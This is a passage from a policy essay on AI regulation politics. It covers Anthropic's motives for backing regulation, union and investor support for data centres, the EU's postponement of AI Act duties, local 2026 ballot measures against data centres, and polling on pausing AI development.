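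Anthropic's employees give it another reason to support regulation. They provided nearly half of the signatures on the first day's list, and OpenAI's staff had enough influence to help stop a $25 million donation. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A company that recruits this way has to keep its staff convinced that it is sincere.

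Reputation with customers and investors creates a similar incentive, but it requires less of the company. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, argues that developers make safety statements to please one audience and different statements to please another. Its example is OpenAI, whose chief executive told Congress in 2023 that regulation was important. By 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America against China. Anthropic published its November essay 11 days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", but investors responded more favorably, and Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading.

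### What would separate the explanations?

Anthropic would probably praise regulation in public whether its motive was conviction, commercial advantage or concern for reputation, but what it requests in private would depend on the motive. A company that mainly wants to look responsible would publish strong proposals and lobby quietly for weak ones. The October draft fits that pattern fairly well, since it was weaker than the public framework in June. But it is only one document, and Anthropic may have cut it down to what it thought a Republican Congress would pass.

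A law that would burden Anthropic more than its rivals would be a clearer test of Anthropic's motives, because a company seeking advantage would oppose it and one acting from conviction might accept it. The best example would be a long waiting period that applied only to the leading developer, at a time when that was Anthropic.

Anthropic now has a share price, so researchers could also give it the test that Meng and Rode used on companies affected by the climate bill. If its shares tended to rise when a strict AI bill became more likely, that would suggest investors expected it to profit from the rules. If they fell and the company kept lobbying for the bill, there would be much stronger evidence that it was acting from conviction. The rise in its shares after Amodei's essay is weak evidence, because the essay hardly changed the odds of any law passing.

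By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was known to have lobbied for a federal bill that would slow the whole industry. The only bill that clearly would is the Sanders and Casar ban, and Amodei rejects its central idea. However, Amodei had proposed his legal speed limit only days earlier, when the old Congress had almost finished its work. He has promised to make passing his proposals one of his top priorities, and would leave states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts the company will oppose strong legislation in practice, but says he would love to be wrong.

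## Who else has come to depend on AI, and who has organised against it?

The entrenchment claim holds only if limits on AI would be opposed by more than a few developers, some of whom now say they want to slow down. Other people also depend on AI for jobs, tax revenue and business, but, as Olson argued, people with something to lose don't necessarily act to protect it. Actions such as lobbying against a bill, signing a letter or refusing to endorse a candidate are better evidence than dependence alone.

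### Construction unions

Data centres have given American building unions more work than many of their leaders have ever seen. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours worked by building trades members in central Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of the electricians' union Local 26 in the Washington area. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. For *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, Hsu (2026) interviewed an apprentice in Virginia who earned $43 an hour before overtime, worked 60 hours a week and was saving for a house.

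The unions have used their political influence to protect this work. According to AP, they opposed a statewide moratorium on data centres in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and an effort to end the sales tax exemption that helped make Virginia the world's largest data-centre market. They also opposed standards in Illinois that would have required data centres to supply their own energy. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, says she has struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her data-centre bill because it competes with a union-backed bill that she considers weaker. Bolt (2026), in *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America’s Future*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that unions have withheld endorsements from candidates who oppose data centres, and that a Kansas union backed a Republican.

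In September 2026, five building unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the private equity firm Blackstone and its data-centre company QTS in a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the group will campaign in seven states, offering to help officials write standards for data centres in the hope of preventing moratoriums. The alliance closely resembles the self-protecting constituency that the claim predicts. The unions bring members who live and vote in those states, whom OpenAI and Blackstone could not easily supply themselves.

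But the unions are defending construction work, whatever the buildings are used for. Most of the data centres Local 26 has built are for cloud storage, banking and streaming. A rule that delayed a model's release would not reduce electricians' work, at least at first, but a limit on new training sites would reduce it a lot. Most of the jobs at a site end when the building is finished, so the unions need new projects to keep their members employed.

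Only part of the labour movement defends data centres. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. Leicht expected white-collar workers to resist AI as dockworkers resisted automated ports.

### Towns, utilities and investors

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's best-known cluster of data centres and taxes the servers inside them. Hsu reports that the revenue has paid for schools, libraries and recreation centres, and for a cut in residents' property tax. Losing the industry would be painful for a county in this position. Even so, Local 26's political coordinator, Don Slaiman, was the one spending hours at council meetings in the region, making this argument about tax revenue to officials and residents who didn't want more data centres.

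Colgan and colleagues would expect officials to protect such a valuable industry without much prompting, and several governors did at first. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025, then tightened the rules for data centres in August 2026. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promoted his state as a centre of AI development, went further that month. He halted approvals for new data centres and said the companies had "dug their own grave". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Public Citizen found Texas was still issuing some permits despite the halt. Even so, neither governor was willing to be seen defending the industry once voters had turned against it.

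Utilities gain customers from data centres, but they also risk building power lines and plants for demand that never arrives. AEP Ohio wanted the growth, but in 2025 it shifted the risk onto the AI industry by persuading state regulators to make large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Technology companies had opposed the plan.

Investors are divided too. Blackstone and SoftBank are paying to prevent moratoriums, just as Andreessen and Horowitz are paying to elect friendly legislators. But National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that restrictions make existing data centres and already-approved sites more valuable, because they face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Their owners could therefore profit from a construction moratorium, and Stigler would expect some of them to recognise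 this.

### Government and business users

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in February 2026 was the most visible political action by a government user of AI. The dispute was over how the military could use existing models, so it is little evidence of whether the Pentagon would oppose slower training. In June the government also halted an Anthropic launch, which suggests that a government that uses AI will not always protect its development.

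American businesses that use AI have mostly acted through general associations such as CalChamber, which opposed SB 1047 and SB 53. It is hard to tell from its letters opposing the bills whether the members that use AI or the members that develop it cared more. In Europe, large companies that use AI signed an appeal in their own names.

### Europe's delay

The European Union is the best test of whether users of AI will help limit its regulation, because its AI Act was already law when the companies asked for more time. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train.

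In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" on both sets of duties for two years. Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and the supermarket chain Carrefour signed, and none of them sells frontier models. The signatories complained that European rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, didn't sign because he thought the request didn't go far enough.

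However, the letter came from the AI industry as well as from companies that use AI. One signer was Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and the group behind the letter, the EU AI Champions Initiative, was led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm with a stake in Mistral. The letter still supports the claim in one respect, since General Catalyst could hardly have recruited some of Europe's best-known companies if they had no use for AI.

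A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI part of the package came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
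|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change | None |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The companies therefore got much of what they asked for on uses of AI, but nothing on the models themselves. The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

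In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the spending that digital companies and associations had declared in the EU's lobbying register. The total was about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023, with Meta alone declaring €10 million. These totals cover competition, privacy and every other digital subject, so spending on the AI Act can't be separated out. They also leave out companies such as Airbus and Lufthansa, which the register lists under other industries.

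The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. A company that follows the official technical standards for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the law, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish them in 2025 but were running more than a year late. Without them, the maker of an AI tool for reading X-rays would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing. Several member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The missing standards were probably a real reason for the delay, because the Commission's first proposal tied the new start dates to their arrival, with the dates in the table as a final deadline.

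Politicians also pressed for a delay for their own reasons. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's main report on its weak competitiveness, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was attacking European digital regulation as unfair to American companies. Given this pressure and the late standards, the EU might well have postponed the duties even without the letter.

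The campaign in Europe is good evidence that companies outside the AI industry will publicly oppose AI rules, but weaker evidence that they will fight a slowdown. The duties that the EU postponed would have directly cost Carrefour or BNP Paribas money, because the duties apply to the AI systems such companies use, but they wouldn't have delayed the training of any model. A bank that already has a good AI model for checking documents would lose much less from waiting a year for a better one, and might not lobby against the wait.

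### Local fights over data centres

AI's growth has also created opponents, most visibly near the industry's data centres. Early resistance came from groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution, which challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre in Tennessee. Neighbours of other projects have objected to noise, water use, diesel generators and the effect on their electricity bills.

The tracking project Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The later figure covers 17 projects, eight of which were blocked. The dollar totals make the opposition look stronger than it was, because they count a delayed project at its full value. One $17 billion development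 near Atlanta is included because the county imposed a 180-day moratorium. Companies were also proposing far more data centres than before, so disputes were likely to rise even if residents hadn't become more hostile.

By the autumn of 2026, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres, according to figures from the research firm Heatmap Pro cited in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Governor Hochul of New York had ordered a one-year pause on new ones.

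### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, by the National Law Review's count. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers counted slightly different sets of measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful restrictions, nearly half of them in Ohio.

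Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds that residents, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. An activist group may well exaggerate such a figure, but the votes would be a striking failure for political spending even if the industry's advantage was much smaller.

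The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes measures that covered single towns and counties, not whole states. Most weren't bans, although the headline claims that all ten states "voted to ban them". A common type, especially in the Midwest, limits how much electricity a new data centre may draw, typically to 25 megawatts. Others require voters to approve each large project or impose a pause of around 180 days. In Kansas, voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

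A 25-megawatt limit still matters for AI development, because it allows an ordinary data centre but rules out a campus for training frontier models. How much it slows AI depends on whether developers can build elsewhere. A company that Urbana turns away can try thousands of other American towns, in the next county or in another state. State law often protects existing approvals, so many projects that already have permits will go ahead.

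Developers would find a state's moratorium on building data centres much harder to avoid than a town's. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the race for governor of Texas, has promised one. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, relaying Reuters, reports that Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. The new governor of Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms, also campaigned partly on a moratorium. If both governors impose one, developers may have to wait longer for computing power, which could slow AI more than any state safety law has.

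Some analysts quoted in the same article think tighter regulation is more likely than broad bans. The American Infrastructure Alliance is counting on that. A poll it commissioned in Ohio found that 67% of people had an unfavourable view of data centres and 18% a favourable one, but that opinion reversed if the companies promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The Alliance has an interest in that result, so the size of the reversal is doubtful. Offering such benefits is still a sensible strategy, because money can settle concerns about electricity bills, though not concerns about superintelligence.

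### Proposals in Congress and inside the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would pause all new data-centre construction until AI safeguards are in place. This would be a blunt way to slow AI down, because developers could keep training models in existing data centres, while a bank that needed somewhere to store its records would have to wait.

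Congress has been far more willing to make data centres cover the costs they create. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, according to The Western Journal's *AI Companies and Major Unions Join Together for New Data Center Push*. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would protect other customers from the costs of serving data centres and change the federal permit process. Trump has told communities they will end up "backwards and poor" if they reject data centres, but he too says the companies should compensate residents and supply their own power. A deal like this would remove a major source of opposition to data centres without limiting AI development.

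A few incoming legislators want to restrict AI development itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, would ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause on AI development. His election shows that a dispute over land and electricity can put someone in Congress who wants a slowdown, although most voters who object to data centres haven't been asked to support one.

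The companies' growth has also produced opponents among their own staff. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter on pacing AI research. They are far fewer than the building unions' members, but staff objections at OpenAI helped stop Brockman's second donation to Leading the Future.

### How much do voters care?

The most widely quoted figure from the midterms comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, however, describe the question as being about data centres alone. CBS reported a similar result and says its exit poll interviewed thousands of voters.

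Voters could name as many factors as they liked, and roughly nine in ten named government corruption, with about as many naming the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When they had to choose the most important issue, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, also found those two issues at the top. So few of the many voters who cared about AI considered it the main issue.

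AI had been much lower on the list at the start of the year. In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with an environmental campaign, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues but found that it was rising faster than any other. If Culpepper is right, the industry should worry more about this rise than about the hostility itself.

The best-known poll on a pause is CNBC's, for which one Democratic and one Republican polling firm interviewed 1,000 registered voters between 14 and 18 October. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that 52% wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32% wanted them to continue so as not to fall behind China. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the pause was clearly more popular, but its supporters may not be a majority. Among supporters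 of Trump's MAGA movement, about 55% wanted companies to continue and 27% wanted a pause.

Other polls found that most people want AI to move more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults, who favoured slowing AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. Most of the same people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Both wishes can be met only if China slows down too, and the survey can't show which one voters would give up if it doesn't.

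Using AI hasn't made people defend it politically so far. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, though half said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If dependence on AI had already made people protective of it, more of those who said it was good for them should have approved of it in general. But they have never faced a restriction that would take AI away from them, and they might become more protective if they did.

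### What the polls can't show

Poll results on data centres vary widely with the question and how pollsters find respondents. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports the mildest result, from a poll by the consultancy Milltown. Reuters (2026) published a much more hostile result in the same month, and the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports an earlier one from Gallup.

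| Poll, 2026 | Where the data centre would be | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | In their area | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown, June | Near their home | 34% | 38% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June (4,531 people) | In their community | 57% | 14% |
| CNBC, October (about half of 1,000 voters) | Within 10 miles of home | 63% | 13% |
| NBC exit poll, November | In their community | 76% | – |

Each pollster in the table asked a different question, so the results don't show that opposition fell and then rose. Comparing surveys within one series is safer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that local opposition rose 12 points to 61% between early spring and its next survey. Broader views of AI hardly changed over the same months, so people can turn against data centres without changing their minds about the technology.

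The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed local data centres. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A data centre that was quiet, used little water and paid for its own electricity might satisfy most of those with other objections.

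The same survey found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had already decided to vote against Trump's party may have come to dislike something he was promoting. An exit poll can't settle this either, because voters are poor judges of what caused their own decisions. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted as "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points, but Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that year.

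None of these polls measures how long support for a pause would last once people had to give something up for it. CNBC's question, as UA.News reports it, mentioned China but not how long Congress might take or what would happen to existing AI services. Pollsters would get more useful answers by telling respondents how long the pause would last, whether existing chatbots would keep working and whether China had agreed to join.
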